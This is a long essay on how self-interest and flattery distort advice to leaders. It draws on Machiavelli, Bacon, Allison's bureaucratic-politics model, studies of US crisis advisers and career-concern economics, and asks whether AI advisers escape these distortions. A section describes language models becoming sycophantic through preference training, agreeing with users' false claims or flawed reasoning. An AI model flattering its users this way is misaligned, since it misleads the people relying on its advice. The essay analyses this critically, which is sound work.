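# Self-interest in human advice and whether AI advisers are free of it

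## Advisers who serve themselves and advisers who flatter

Ministers and company directors depend on advisers because they can't master every question they have to decide. But an adviser usually knows more about the matter than the person deciding, and may have reasons to slant the account. In recent years, people in these positions have also begun to consult AI systems, chiefly large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. Supporters point out that a program has no career or department to protect. Critics reply that developers train these programs in a way that rewards agreement with the user. Both sides may be right, in which case the choice between a human and an AI adviser depends on which slant does more damage.

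Four terms help distinguish self-serving advice from flattery. The *principal*, a word from the economics of delegation, is the person who receives the advice and decides. An *agenda* is an interest of the adviser's that pulls the advice away from what serves the principal. The resulting error is a *self-serving distortion*, whether or not the adviser is aware of it. *Pressure to please* is whatever rewards an adviser for agreeing with the principal, such as the principal's gratitude or, for a program, a higher score during training.

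### Two dangers in the old handbooks

The distinction is at least five centuries old. Machiavelli discussed self-serving advisers and flatterers in separate chapters of *The Prince*, the manual for rulers he was writing in 1513.

In chapter 22 of *The Prince*, Machiavelli offers a test for self-serving ministers that he claims never fails. A prince who sees a minister "think more of himself than of you" can never rely on him. Machiavelli's remedy is to tie the minister's interests to the prince's. The prince should honour and enrich the man until he wants nothing further, and give him tasks that he could not carry out without the prince, so that he dreads any change of ruler.

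In chapter 23, on flatterers, Machiavelli puts much of the blame on the prince. Courts are full of flatterers because men take such pleasure in their own affairs that they deceive themselves about them. A prince can stop flattery only by showing that the truth does not offend him, yet if everyone may tell him the truth, he loses their respect. Machiavelli therefore advises him to choose a few wise men and let only them speak frankly, and only on what he asks. He should make it clear that the more freely they speak, the better he likes it, and be angry if he catches one holding back.

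The first remedy rewards the adviser so that he gives up other interests, and the second removes the penalty for disagreeing. Machiavelli does not mention that the first can undo the second. A minister who owes his wealth and office to one man has little reason to serve anybody else, but he also has a strong reason not to annoy that man. Chapter 23 is mainly about flattery, but near its end Machiavelli also warns that the councillors of an unwise prince will all think of their own interests, and that the prince will be unable to correct or even understand them.

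A century later the English statesman Francis Bacon, in *Of Counsel*, listed three dangers of taking advice: secrets may leak, the ruler may look weaker for having asked, and counsellors may advise for their own good more than for his. Against the third he recommended choosing people of honest character and knowing them well. He also trusted counsellors to watch one another, since they are seldom united enough to hide a man who speaks from "faction or private ends".

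Bacon leaves flattery off his numbered list but offers remedies for it later in the essay. He wants a counsellor to be skilled in his master's business rather than in his master's nature, because one who studies his master's nature will feed his moods. He advises rulers to hear opinions separately as well as together, since people talk more freely in private. Watching advisers helps a king guard against their agendas, but to avoid flattery he has to watch his own behavior. Bacon says a king presiding over his council should not reveal which way he leans, or his counsellors will sing him "a song of placebo" (Latin for "I shall please").

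Bacon's *Of Wisdom for a Man's Self*, which Project Gutenberg includes in its text of the *Essays*, also bears on how to measure the harm. He compares the selfish servant to a player who weights his bowl so that it curves. He is troubled most that the servant's gain is on the scale of a servant's fortune while the master's loss is on the scale of the master's, and he says such men would set a house on fire to roast their eggs. They often keep their master's confidence because they take care to please him while they profit, so the same adviser can both flatter and serve himself.

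### One decision and five advisers

An invented case shows how the slants differ. A defence minister must decide whether to cancel a new armoured vehicle. The programme is six years late and has cost twice its budget, and the prototypes still fail their tests. The evidence, fairly weighed, favours cancelling. Five advisers come to see her.

The first runs the procurement directorate, where 400 people work on the vehicle. He tells her that the engineers have nearly solved the faults and that the army has no alternative. His advice protects his *turf*, meaning his department's budget, tasks and standing. He may well believe what he says, since his staff bring him the encouraging test results first.

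Her deputy owes his rise to a general who opposed the vehicle from the start and has been criticised for that for years. Cancellation would vindicate the general, so the deputy urges cancellation. This is *factional loyalty*, advice that protects a patron or group inside the organisation. The advice happens to be right, but he would have urged cancellation even if the programme were sound.

*Career positioning* means choosing advice for its effect on one's own reputation and promotion. For example, an official due for promotion in the spring might propose a rescue plan with herself in charge, because the promotion board admires people who take on hard projects and she will have moved to another post before anyone can tell whether the plan worked.

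The finance director suggests an independent review lasting eighteen months. At 40 million a month, the ministry would spend another 720 million before deciding anything. But if the minister cancels and a war breaks out, the newspapers will ask who advised her to cancel, and few officials lose their posts for recommending a review. *Blame avoidance* means giving advice that is easy to defend if things go wrong instead of advice that is more likely to succeed.

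The fifth adviser has no stake in the vehicle. On Sunday he watched the minister call it vital to the army in a television interview, and on Monday he brings her the case for giving it another year. If she had called it a scandal, he would have brought her an equally polished case for cancelling it.

If the minister changes her mind, this man's advice changes with it, while the other four keep their recommendations. If instead the procurement chief moves to a directorate that would inherit the money, his advice may well reverse, even though the minister's opinion and the facts about the vehicle have not changed. Flattery depends on the principal's view, while self-serving advice depends on the adviser's situation, so an adviser with an agenda may disagree with the principal. That disagreement is sometimes useful, because the only person who tells a minister to cancel a failing vehicle she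 is determined to keep may be a deputy who wants to vindicate a patron.

The difference also matters when she asks for more opinions. The four advisers with agendas tell her to continue, to cancel, to reorganise and to wait, and their disagreement at least alerts her that something needs checking. Four flatterers would all repeat her own answer. Mistakes that several advisers share are called *correlated errors*, and consulting more advisers of the same kind does not remove them.

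Among humans, the line is less clear than the example suggests, because flatterers usually want something too. The distinction depends on whether the advice follows what the principal wants to hear, not on how selfish the adviser is. Career positioning can fall on either side. If the minister herself decides the promotion, the ambitious official gains most by agreeing with her, which is flattery. If a board or a future employer decides it, ambition may lead the official to give quite different advice. A *conflict of interest* exists whenever the adviser, or whoever pays the adviser, gains from advice that is worse for the principal, as when the manufacturer pays the consultant who assesses its vehicle.

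### Why people say that a language model has no self-interest

People wanted advisers with nothing at stake long before there were computers. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, his 1651 treatise on the state, defined counsel as advice whose reasons come from the benefit to the person who receives it. His first condition for a good counsellor was that the counsellor's interests should not conflict with that person's. He thought rulers were worse placed than ordinary people, who learn about the world from things they see and touch, which act on them "without passion or interest of their own". A state learns through counsellors, whose private ends often make their advice suspect. Bacon had earlier seen books as a partial remedy, since they "will speak plain, when counsellors blanch", and a dead author has nothing to fear from a king.

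Developers first train a large language model on an enormous quantity of text, including many books, repeatedly adjusting it to better predict the next word or word fragment. The model picks up facts and styles of argument from this text, along with the writers' prejudices. Developers then refine it in a second phase called post-training, which is an increasing focus of efforts to improve these systems, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on an international scientific assessment of AI.

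Much of the pressure to please comes from one part of this second phase, *preference training*. The model produces several answers to the same question. Human judges, or another AI model standing in for them, rate which answer is better, and the developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. If judges prefer answers that agree with them, the adjustment favours agreement.

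Researchers call the resulting behaviour *sycophancy*. The communication scholars Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define it as a tendency to validate, amplify or align with a user's assertions excessively or uncritically, and they distinguish three forms. The model's sycophancy towards the minister could be informational, if it agrees with her false claim that the vehicle passed a trial; cognitive, if it endorses her reasoning that the money already spent justifies spending more; or affective, if it feeds her anger at the manufacturer. On their definition, a reply is sycophantic because it is oriented towards pleasing the user, so the advice may still be correct on a given day, as the deputy's was.

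In the same paper, Du and colleagues write that an AI system holds no "self-interest in the conventional sense", a claim on which the case for AI advisers rests. Human flatterers act deliberately, to advance themselves within a hierarchy whose rules everyone understands. Du and colleagues attribute a model's agreeableness to its training data, the objectives its developers chose and the design of the product. The paper is theoretical, drawing on earlier studies and reporting no experiment of its own, so the claim about self-interest is a premise that still needs testing.

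Their comparison also shows practical differences between courtiers and language models. A skilled courtier steers the conversation towards subjects that invite praise, and endorses a position before the principal has finished stating it. A language model mostly reacts, and tends to agree once the user has made a view explicit. If that is right, Bacon's advice to keep one's inclination hidden should work better with a model than it did with courtiers, who could guess. However, people often flatter in front of colleagues, who may laugh at them for it, while a conversation with a chatbot normally has no witnesses. Du and colleagues also describe sycophantic replies as the product of statistical tendencies that apply across all topics and users, which makes correlated errors likely if many officials consult the same model.

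In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI-generated avatar, as the country's "minister" for public procurement, the buying of goods and services by the state. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* quotes him as saying that Diella needs no pay and "has no personal interests". The script of the avatar's video message to parliament repeated the point in the first person, according to Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI” anticorupție*, a Romanian report based on *The New York Times*. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that Rama also argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. His argument covers faction, favours and the fear of blame fairly well, but it leaves out the wish to please.

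It also leaves out other people's interests. A program with none of its own may still reflect those of whoever builds it, pays for it or writes its instructions. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported, a year after Diella's launch, that prosecutors were investigating the agency that developed it over alleged bid-rigging.

### Two quantities to measure

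For a principal who is choosing between a human adviser and an AI one, the argument comes down to two quantities. The first is how much error agendas cause in human advice. The second is how much more error an AI adviser's pressure to please causes than the pressure that human advisers already feel. Call the first *A*, and write *P* for the error that comes from pleasing. If the two advisers know equally much and the model carries nobody else's agenda, replacing the human improves the advice when

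*A* > *P*(AI) − *P*(human).

In a made-up example, a competent adviser with no slant would be wrong in 20 of 100 decisions like the minister's. Her officials' agendas spoil another 10 and their wish to please spoils 5 more, so they are wrong 35 times. A model that spoils 12 decisions by trying to please is wrong 32 times, fewer than the officials. If it spoils 18, it is wrong 38 times, and the minister would have done better to keep her officials. The model and the officials do equally well if it spoils 15.

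In real cases, the two kinds of error do not simply add up, because an adviser's agenda sometimes leads them to resist a principal's mistake, as the deputy's did, and removing agendas removes that resistance too. Counting wrong decisions also treats them as equally harmful, which Bacon's burning house shows they are not. A better measure would be how much each error harms the principal, however little the adviser gained by it.

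Researchers can estimate both quantities by making the two changes that separated the flatterer from his colleagues. To measure the effect of an agenda, they compare advice on the same case from people who stand to gain from one answer and people who do not. To measure the effect of wanting to please, they ask the same question twice and change only the opinion that the principal expresses. The second experiment is hard to run on a human adviser, who remembers the first conversation and wonders why the minister is asking again. With a language model, researchers can open a fresh session each time and repeat the question a thousand times.

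## How departments shape the advice a leader hears

The head of the procurement directorate, defending the armoured vehicle and the 400 people who work on it, behaves as a well-known theory of government predicts. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the American political scientist Allison (1968) used three models to explain why the United States responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 with a naval blockade. In his rational model, the government is a single actor weighing advantages against disadvantages. In his organisational model, it is a set of large bodies carrying out their established routines. In his bargaining model, which he called bureaucratic politics and later governmental politics, decisions result from top officials pulling against one another. Allison published the work as a journal article in 1969, expanded it into the book *Essence of Decision*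 in 1971 and revised the book with Philip Zelikow in 1999.

### Seats and stands

The main players in the bargaining model are people in particular jobs. In Washington these are the president, the secretaries of State, Defense and the Treasury, the director of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) and the president's national security adviser. Staff, career officials, members of Congress and journalists are also involved, but less central. No president can attend to everything, so each official has some discretion. Their duties differ, so they see the same problem differently. Each also has stakes in the answer, which Allison sorted into national, organisational and personal goals. They bargain under deadlines, while hundreds of other matters compete for their attention. Sometimes one group wins, but more often the government does something that none of them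 intended.

Allison wrote that responsible people are obliged to fight for what they believe is right, because a wrong choice could do irreparable damage. A department head can therefore slant his advice towards his department while thinking only of the country.

The most useful part of the theory for a leader deciding how far to trust an adviser is Miles's law, a saying that Allison adopted: "where you stand depends on where you sit". If the law holds, a leader can predict much of the advice from the adviser's job title. Diplomats would recommend talks, defence officials would recommend force, and officials who switched between the two jobs would change their advice to match. Allison and Zelikow wrote more cautiously in 1999 that an official's seat gives "significant clues about a likely stand".

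On 4 October 1962 American officials, who had begun to suspect that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba, decided to send a high-altitude U-2 spy plane over the west of the island. The plane that photographed the missiles did not fly until 14 October. Allison traced the ten-day delay to a dispute about who should fly it. Defense Department officials argued that Soviet defences might now shoot a U-2 down, and that if they did, it would be better for the pilot to be a uniformed officer than a CIA agent. CIA officials replied that this was an intelligence operation, and that their own U-2s had modifications that helped them evade Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. State Department officials pressed for something less risky, such as drones. After five days the Air Force won. Its first attempt may have ended when a plane lost engine power, though Allison warned that the details are sketchy.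 After a second round of argument, Air Force pilots learned to fly the CIA's planes, and the flight succeeded.

Each of these arguments was reasonable on its own, and a listener would have learned true things about planes and risks. But the Air Force and the CIA had long disputed which of them should control U-2 flights, and each concluded that the merits favoured itself. Allison thought the delay nearly inevitable, since many jobs don't clearly belong to one department and vigorous organisations try to expand.

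### Why bargain with people you can dismiss?

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, challenge the bargaining model by asking why a president would bargain with senior officials whom he appointed, can dismiss at any time and has the authority to command. A superior will avoid bargaining with subordinates if he can, because he weakens his position if he loses and, by bargaining at all, concedes that they may have goals of their own.

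Stephen Krasner had made a similar objection in 1972. He argued that the president picks heads of the large departments who share his values. The president can compel officials to bring him alternatives when a question interests him, and they have reason to fear his anger even when it doesn't. Robert Art added in 1973 that senior officials often share a view of the world, which leaves them little to bargain about. They agreed unanimously on the need for force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, and only one or two principal advisers questioned it over Cuba and Vietnam. If they do split, the president gains freedom, because some of them will support whatever he chooses.

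Bendor and Hammond allow two exceptions. Officials with supporters outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, can make trouble for a president who overrules them. Officials who know more than the president can influence which problems he notices, what advice he gets and how his decision is carried out. A president can reduce their advantage in knowledge by keeping several sources of information and studying the matter himself, so these officials have most influence when he does not realise how little he knows.

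They also separate goals from beliefs, which matters for any attempt to measure agendas. Two officials who want the same outcome may quarrel bitterly over how to reach it. Allison's account of the 1962 debate among Kennedy's advisers does not make clear whether they disagreed about goals or about how to reach them. Angry disagreement among advisers is therefore poor evidence that any of them is defending their department's interests.

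A leader's power to appoint and dismiss officials has limited effect on the lower levels of a department. Franklin Roosevelt, in a remark that Allison quotes, compared trying to change anything in the Navy to punching a feather bed, which returns to its old shape when the puncher is exhausted. But Roosevelt was complaining about officials who did not carry out what he wanted, whereas Miles's law concerns what officials recommend to a leader in person, when the leader's power over them is greatest.

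Another objection is that most research on the subject dealt with the United States, as David Welch pointed out in his 1992 reassessment of Allison's work. The law is also hard to refute. When Hillary Clinton took hawkish positions as secretary of state, two scholars explained them by saying they served other interests of her department. If every recommendation fits some departmental interest, knowing an adviser's department doesn't help predict what they will recommend.

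### What officials told presidents in 61 crises

Robert Schub, the political scientist who pressed this last objection, tested Miles's law in a study published in 2022. He specified in advance that, if the law holds, civilians at the Defense Department should favour more aggressive action in a crisis than officials at the State Department.

Schub assembled 61 occasions, from Eisenhower's presidency to Carter's, on which a president and his advisers considered using force. He drew mostly on *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the US government's published diplomatic records, and kept only memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended. This left 382 documents in which 176 people spoke or wrote 5,404 times. He sorted the advisers into five groups: the State Department, the CIA, the White House staff, the Joint Chiefs, and the rest of the Defense Department.

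Schub's own theory was that departments divide up knowledge. Embassies report on politics abroad, and military staffs count tanks. Advisers use their limited time with a president to push what they know best, and presidents expect them to stick to it. Barack Obama reportedly rebuked his secretary of state, John Kerry, for bringing him military plans on Syria. Schub also thought that an enemy's politics are harder to observe than its forces. A reconnaissance plane can photograph a missile, for example, but not a government's willingness to keep fighting.

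To test this, Schub labelled 475 passages by hand as military or political. Military passages dealt with the quality, capabilities or location of forces, and political ones with the enemy's domestic politics, its resolve, or the difficulty of turning a victory in battle into a settlement. A research assistant working separately chose the same label 82 per cent of the time. Schub then trained a simple statistical program to predict the label from a passage's words. In tests on labelled passages held back from training, it classified 88 per cent correctly. He ran it on everything each agency's officials had said in each crisis, and scored the result from 0 (military) to 1 (political).

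He measured uncertainty by counting how many of an agency's words came from a list of 96, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". He judged policy recommendations by hand, because the same proposal can be hawkish or dovish depending on the alternatives. For example, conventional bombing is dovish when others propose nuclear weapons and hawkish when others propose sending arms.

State Department officials talked more about politics. The average score was 0.55, and theirs was at least 0.09 higher, even when Schub compared agencies only within the same crisis. When North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane, for example, the Joint Chiefs and Defense officials scored 0.35 on average, and State officials scored 0.89. Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korean harbours, while State officials considered how Moscow and Pyongyang would react. The result is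 weaker if each agency's advice counts simply as military or political, because State then differs clearly from the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department but not much from the White House staff.

State officials also expressed more uncertainty. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Defense officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while Thomas Mann of the State Department warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were uncertain. Words from the list made up 5.6 per cent of what State officials said and 5.0 per cent of what the others said, a relative difference of 12 per cent, give or take 11 points. The gap widens to 38 per cent, give or take 27, when State officials talk about politics and military advisers talk about military matters. So part of the difference comes from the subject. Part seems to come from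 expertise, since people who know a subject well also know which questions about it nobody can yet answer. Schub found some sign that State officials are more cautious by temperament or training, but the effect was small.

The evidence is stronger for the finding about political content than for the one about uncertainty. Schub compared statistical models with and without the State Department as an explanation, using a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under one model than the other. The factor was 116 for political content and 2.6 for uncertainty.

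The two departments took essentially the same policy position in nearly half the crises. Defense civilians were more aggressive in 30 per cent and State officials in 25 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce. Some officials were consistent, such as Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, who never took the most aggressive position. Others were more aggressive in some crises than in others. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird approved. Three years later Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers consented to it.

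Schub's test covers one kind of departmental interest, the supposed preference of defence officials for force. With 61 crises, it could also miss a modest difference. And a department can serve itself without being hawkish or dovish. The Air Force and the CIA argued for days over who should fly the U-2, but Schub's scale would not capture that dispute because it measures how aggressive State's position is relative to Defense's. He did show that leaders cannot infer an adviser's position on war from the adviser's department.

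### Ignorance that looks like interest

Allison's own account of the missile crisis includes a case in which an adviser's department strongly shaped the advice, while self-interest may have mattered little. Most of the president's advisers, and Kennedy himself, at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would destroy only the missiles. They left the details to the Air Force. Its planners started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed extensive bombing of missile sites, storage depots, airports and the guns facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, which implied that they might be gone before the bombers arrived, so a small strike seemed too risky. When Kennedy asked again on 21 October, General Walter Sweeney told him that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90 per cent effectiveness.

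In the second week of the crisis, someone looked more closely and found that the missiles, though mobile, took six days to move and reassemble. The narrow strike then became an option again. Allison concluded that the advice that had ruled it out was false.

Some officers may have preferred a larger attack, and the guns at Guantánamo were a favour to the Navy. But a planner with no preference, or a language model, would have given Kennedy much the same answer if working from the same plan and manual.

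This affects whether a principal gains by replacing a human adviser with an AI one. The case for replacement depends on *A*, the error that agendas cause. If departments shape what advisers know more than what they want, part of the error that looks like *A* is really missing knowledge, and replacing the adviser does not remove it. In the earlier made-up example, agendas caused 10 errors in the officials' 100 decisions, and a model that made 12 errors by trying to please still did better overall, with 32 errors to the officials' 35. Suppose 6 of those 10 errors actually came from what the officials' departments had never found out, and the model works from the same files. The model then makes 38 errors, and the officials are the better advisers.

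Partial knowledge also needs a different remedy. An adviser who knows only about missiles can be honest, and this narrow knowledge does no harm if the leader also hears from someone who knows the enemy's politics. It does harm when the leader hears from only one department, or when that department's advisers speak confidently about subjects outside their competence.

### Budgets and routine business

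A department is least likely to get away with putting its own interests first during a crisis. The president is directly involved, the stakes are national, and officials who mislead him risk their jobs, as some at the CIA found after the failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Decisions such as whether to bomb a harbour also tend not to bring a department more funding. Schub thought that Miles's law might work better outside crises, when leaders watch less closely and some choices bring a department clear rewards.

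In 1975, Wilfrid Kohl compared several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates. According to Bendor and Hammond, he found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely when the president and his closest aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Most of a government's work in an ordinary week meets one of these conditions.

Allison thought that organisations judge their health by the staff assigned to them and the funds they receive. He also thought that their budgets grow or shrink from last year's figure, and that their stake in a project keeps it going well after its costs exceed its benefits. The last point closely describes the armoured vehicle. One of his examples was the Navy, which had recently rejected the F-111B, an aircraft that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had pressed on it in a major intervention in its procurement. In the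 Soviet Union, the Ground Forces controlled missiles until 1960 and had no interest in intercontinental war. Allison thought this helped explain why the country was slow to build intercontinental missiles.

These examples are suggestive, but Allison chose them to illustrate his theory, and self-interest is not the only possible explanation. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, although supporting ground troops was the more likely task in wars such as Vietnam. The Air Force may have been protecting its own role, or it may have been acting out of habit because it had always imagined war in one way. Routine policy can also divide people within one organization according to their training. At the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and other water projects, newly hired environmental analysts clashed with the civil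 engineers when they raised questions that were standard in their own profession but unfamiliar to the Corps.

Schub looked briefly at internal messages below the president's level during one crisis, the Cambodian seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975. State officials again talked more about politics and expressed more uncertainty, so the division of knowledge does not depend on the president's presence. He also cited research suggesting that diplomats stationed abroad, far from the leader, have more skewed preferences than he found at the top. There is good reason, then, to expect more self-serving advice on ordinary budget decisions than in crises, but the evidence is one comparison of models and a set of examples, rather than a count like Schub's.

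### The adviser's own convictions

Advisers' own outlooks may explain why some favour force and others oppose it, if their departments do not. For *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer, Schub and colleagues collected the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. About 29 per cent were formal meetings of the National Security Council, where the president discusses security with senior officials, and the rest were informal. In all, 1,134 people took part.

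The team wanted to know how hawkish each person in the meetings was, meaning how far they saw force as effective and other states as threatening. They estimated this from biographies, because inferring it from the advice itself would have been circular. To do so, they trained a computer model on Cold War surveys of American foreign policy elites, which contained 15 questions on these attitudes along with details of each respondent's life. They used the model to estimate hawkishness from sex, decade of birth, education, party, and military, combat or diplomatic experience.

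In a sample of 258 of these meetings, about a third of what the president said was a request for information or opinions, and participants openly disagreed in 64 per cent. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend coercion or conflict. Within one administration, the most hawkish speaker's expected share of words related to diplomacy was lower than the least hawkish speaker's by about 73 per cent of the average adviser's share.

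Presidents' decisions were also related to what their advisers said. Jost and colleagues identified 950 decisions towards adversaries, 702 of them conflictual and 248 cooperative. Their statistical model, which gives more weight to advisers who spoke more, predicts over three times as many conflictual decisions for a meeting with the most hawkish set of advisers as for one with the most dovish. These sets are the two extremes, so an ordinary change of personnel would matter much less. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no consistent relationship with the decisions, but there were only eight presidents, so a single unusual one could distort this result.

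Hawkishness varied 5.6 to 27 times as much within administrations as between them, which is evidence against Krasner's claim that presidents surround themselves with people who share their values. A president might still have invited hawks to the meetings at which he already intended to be tough. To guard against this, the team controlled for the topic on the agenda. It also set the meetings aside and compared the hawkishness of the council's senior members with the country's monthly involvement in military disputes. The pattern held, although these checks can't fully replace assigning advisers at random.

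The measure does not completely separate the person from the department. It takes into account whether someone was a serving military officer or diplomat, and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally came out more hawkish than secretaries of state. The main analysis did control for how many people in a meeting came from the Defense Department, the military, the intelligence agencies and the State Department.

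An adviser can favor force out of conviction rather than self-interest. Someone who has always trusted bombing gains nothing personally when the president orders it. Jost and colleagues did not ask whether the hawkish decisions turned out worse, so their results don't show how often such advice is wrong. But a leader choosing an adviser faces a similar problem either way, because advice can lean steadily in one direction even when no department, faction or career is behind it. A language model that learned from human writing could lean in the same way, and would do so in every meeting.

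### Information that never reaches the leader

Departments can also harm a decision when their advisers are honest and well informed but their information doesn't leave the department. Tyler Jost, first author on the study of meetings, wrote *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) about this problem. He calculated that since 1945 states have fallen short of their goals in over half of the international crises they started. He blamed much of this on the rules for passing information between departments and the leader.

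*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of the book, describes the main types of advisory system. In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers all advise the leader and can check each other's claims. In a siloed system, each department reports to the leader but cannot see what the others report, so errors and slanted accounts go unchallenged. In a fragmented system, the leader decides without the departments, and their officials lose the motive to collect information that nobody will use.

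Jost classified the arrangements of 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. Countries with integrated arrangements were significantly less likely than those with siloed or fragmented ones to start crises in which they failed to achieve their aims. Mastro thinks the biggest contribution of Jost's book here is showing that these arrangements predict crisis decisions better than whether a country is a democracy.

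The case studies show the advice that leaders missed. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, set up military outposts on disputed land along the Chinese border because he believed China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India could not hold the outposts, but he had sidelined them, and India lost the war of 1962. In 1999 Nawaz Sharif approved a Pakistani incursion into Kashmir, expecting no strong diplomatic reaction. Pakistan's diplomats understood the likely reaction better, but in a siloed system they could not test the military's advice. Lyndon Johnson made decisions about Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches, away from the National Security Council, while war games indicated that escalation would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South.

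Mastro doubts that the missing information was always as clear as the cases suggest. Officials often have incomplete evidence and interpret it differently, so a leader who had heard them all might still have been misled. Leaders also tend to fit what they hear into what they already believe, so Nehru might have built his outposts even if he had been fully briefed.

According to Jost, leaders often choose the worse arrangements deliberately. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader in public and, in some countries, remove him by force, so leaders who fear their officials keep them apart or at a distance. An AI adviser with access to every department's files would give such a leader the information without strengthening a potential rival. But officials would still have to fill those files. If they came to believe that the leader listened only to the program, they would have the same reason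 to stop looking for information as officials in Jost's fragmented systems.

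## How careers, factions and fear of blame bend advice

Officials may work in several departments over a single career, so an adviser can have a strong personal stake in a decision that does his department no harm. Three of the minister's advisers had such stakes. Her deputy owed his rise to a general, her finance director feared criticism in the newspapers, and the official who proposed herself as head of a rescue plan wanted to impress a promotion board.

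Economists and political scientists have studied all three motives. Some of the evidence concerns recommendations about what to do. The rest concerns *upward reporting*, in which officials tell their superiors what is going on and may leave things out. The difference matters because an AI adviser may still depend on reports that officials write.

### Careers and the wish to look able

Much of the work on career motives starts from a model that the economist Bengt Holmström set out in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In the model, nobody knows how able a manager is, not even the manager. Employers see only results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and they revise their opinion of the manager after each one:

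*new estimate* = *old estimate* + *w* × (*result* − *expected result*).

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and is larger when employers know less. If a single result tells them as much as everything they knew before the first result, *w* is 1/2 for the first result, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. Future pay follows the estimate, so even without a bonus a newcomer has much more reason to work hard than a veteran. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, but a newcomer who slacked would look less able than she is. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and found the results qualitatively unchanged.

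Hard work serves the employer too. But when a manager chooses between projects, the one that does most for her reputation may not be the one that earns most for the firm. Holmström concluded that career motives can help or harm, depending on how closely the benefit to the manager's reputation matches the return to the firm. They match badly for the official with the rescue plan, since the result may come too late to affect anyone's opinion of her.

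Ambition can also make advisers timid. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputation may rationally copy other managers' decisions and ignore their own good information. The paper applied the idea to decisions inside firms as well as to stock markets, and the same reasoning could apply to advisers.

Suppose the minister asks two outside engineers, Anna and then Ben, whether to continue with the armoured vehicle. Each is equally likely to be able or mediocre, and neither knows which. An able engineer reads the test data correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a mediocre one 50 per cent. If both are able, they notice the same things and reach the same view, right or wrong. Before anyone reports, the vehicle is as likely to work as to fail. Anna advises the minister to continue, but Ben's own reading of the data favours cancelling.

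In a few years everyone will know whether the vehicle works, and future clients will judge Ben by what he and Anna advised. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that they should then assign to his being able:

| How the advice turned out | Chance that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65% |
| Ben right, Anna wrong | 53% |
| Both wrong | 46% |
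| Ben wrong, Anna right | 13% |

Ben's reputation falls from 50 to 13 per cent if he makes a mistake alone, but only to 46 per cent if Anna makes the same mistake, because able engineers sometimes go wrong together.

His reading and Anna's cancel out, so he privately gives the vehicle an even chance. If he says "cancel", he can expect a reputation of 33 per cent, midway between 53 and 13. If he says "continue" and people take him at his word, he can expect about 56. Shrewder clients will realise that he would have copied Anna whatever he thought, so his agreement leaves him at 50. Either way, he does better by agreeing. The minister hears two engineers say "continue" and, if she believes them both, puts the vehicle's chances at 74 per cent, although their combined evidence supports only 50.

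Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's model, showed that herding usually doesn't depend on able people making the same mistakes, as Scharfstein and Stein had thought. Suppose that able engineers err independently, and that the vehicle starts with a 60 per cent chance of working. Continuing gains the ministry 100 million if the vehicle works and loses 200 million if it fails. After Anna's favourable report the chance is about 74 per cent, and continuing is worth 21 million on average. Ben's unfavourable reading offsets hers and returns the chance to 60 per cent. Continuing now loses 20 million on average, so the minister ought to cancel. But Ben's reputation depends on whether his forecast is correct, not on how much a mistake costs the ministry. Success is still the likelier outcome, so he says "continue".

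Ottaviani and Sørensen also proved that in a long enough line of such advisers, each with separate evidence, copying is certain to begin eventually, whatever the odds at the start. After that, further opinions add no information. Bacon's advice to hear counsellors separately avoids this problem. If Ben must write down his recommendation before he hears Anna's, he says "cancel" in both examples, because on his own evidence the vehicle will probably fail.

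Career motives can also lead advisers to disagree too much. In their comment, Ottaviani and Sørensen considered advisers who have some private idea of how good they are. With the numbers in the table, Ben would contradict Anna if he put his own chance of being able above two thirds, or above 55 per cent if able engineers erred independently. But once confident advisers speak up, some weak ones contradict their predecessors merely to look confident. Devenow and Welch (1996), reviewing theories of this kind, wrote that managers may "hide in the herd" so that nobody can evaluate them, or "ride the herd" to prove their quality.

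The best evidence comes from professional forecasters, whose long records researchers can check. In a 2000 paper, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon studied analysts who forecast company earnings for brokerage firms. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts, and also after bold forecasts, even when the researchers allowed for accuracy. Inexperienced analysts also strayed less from the consensus. We would expect this from Holmström's weight *w*, since a single forecast counts for more when the forecaster has a short record.

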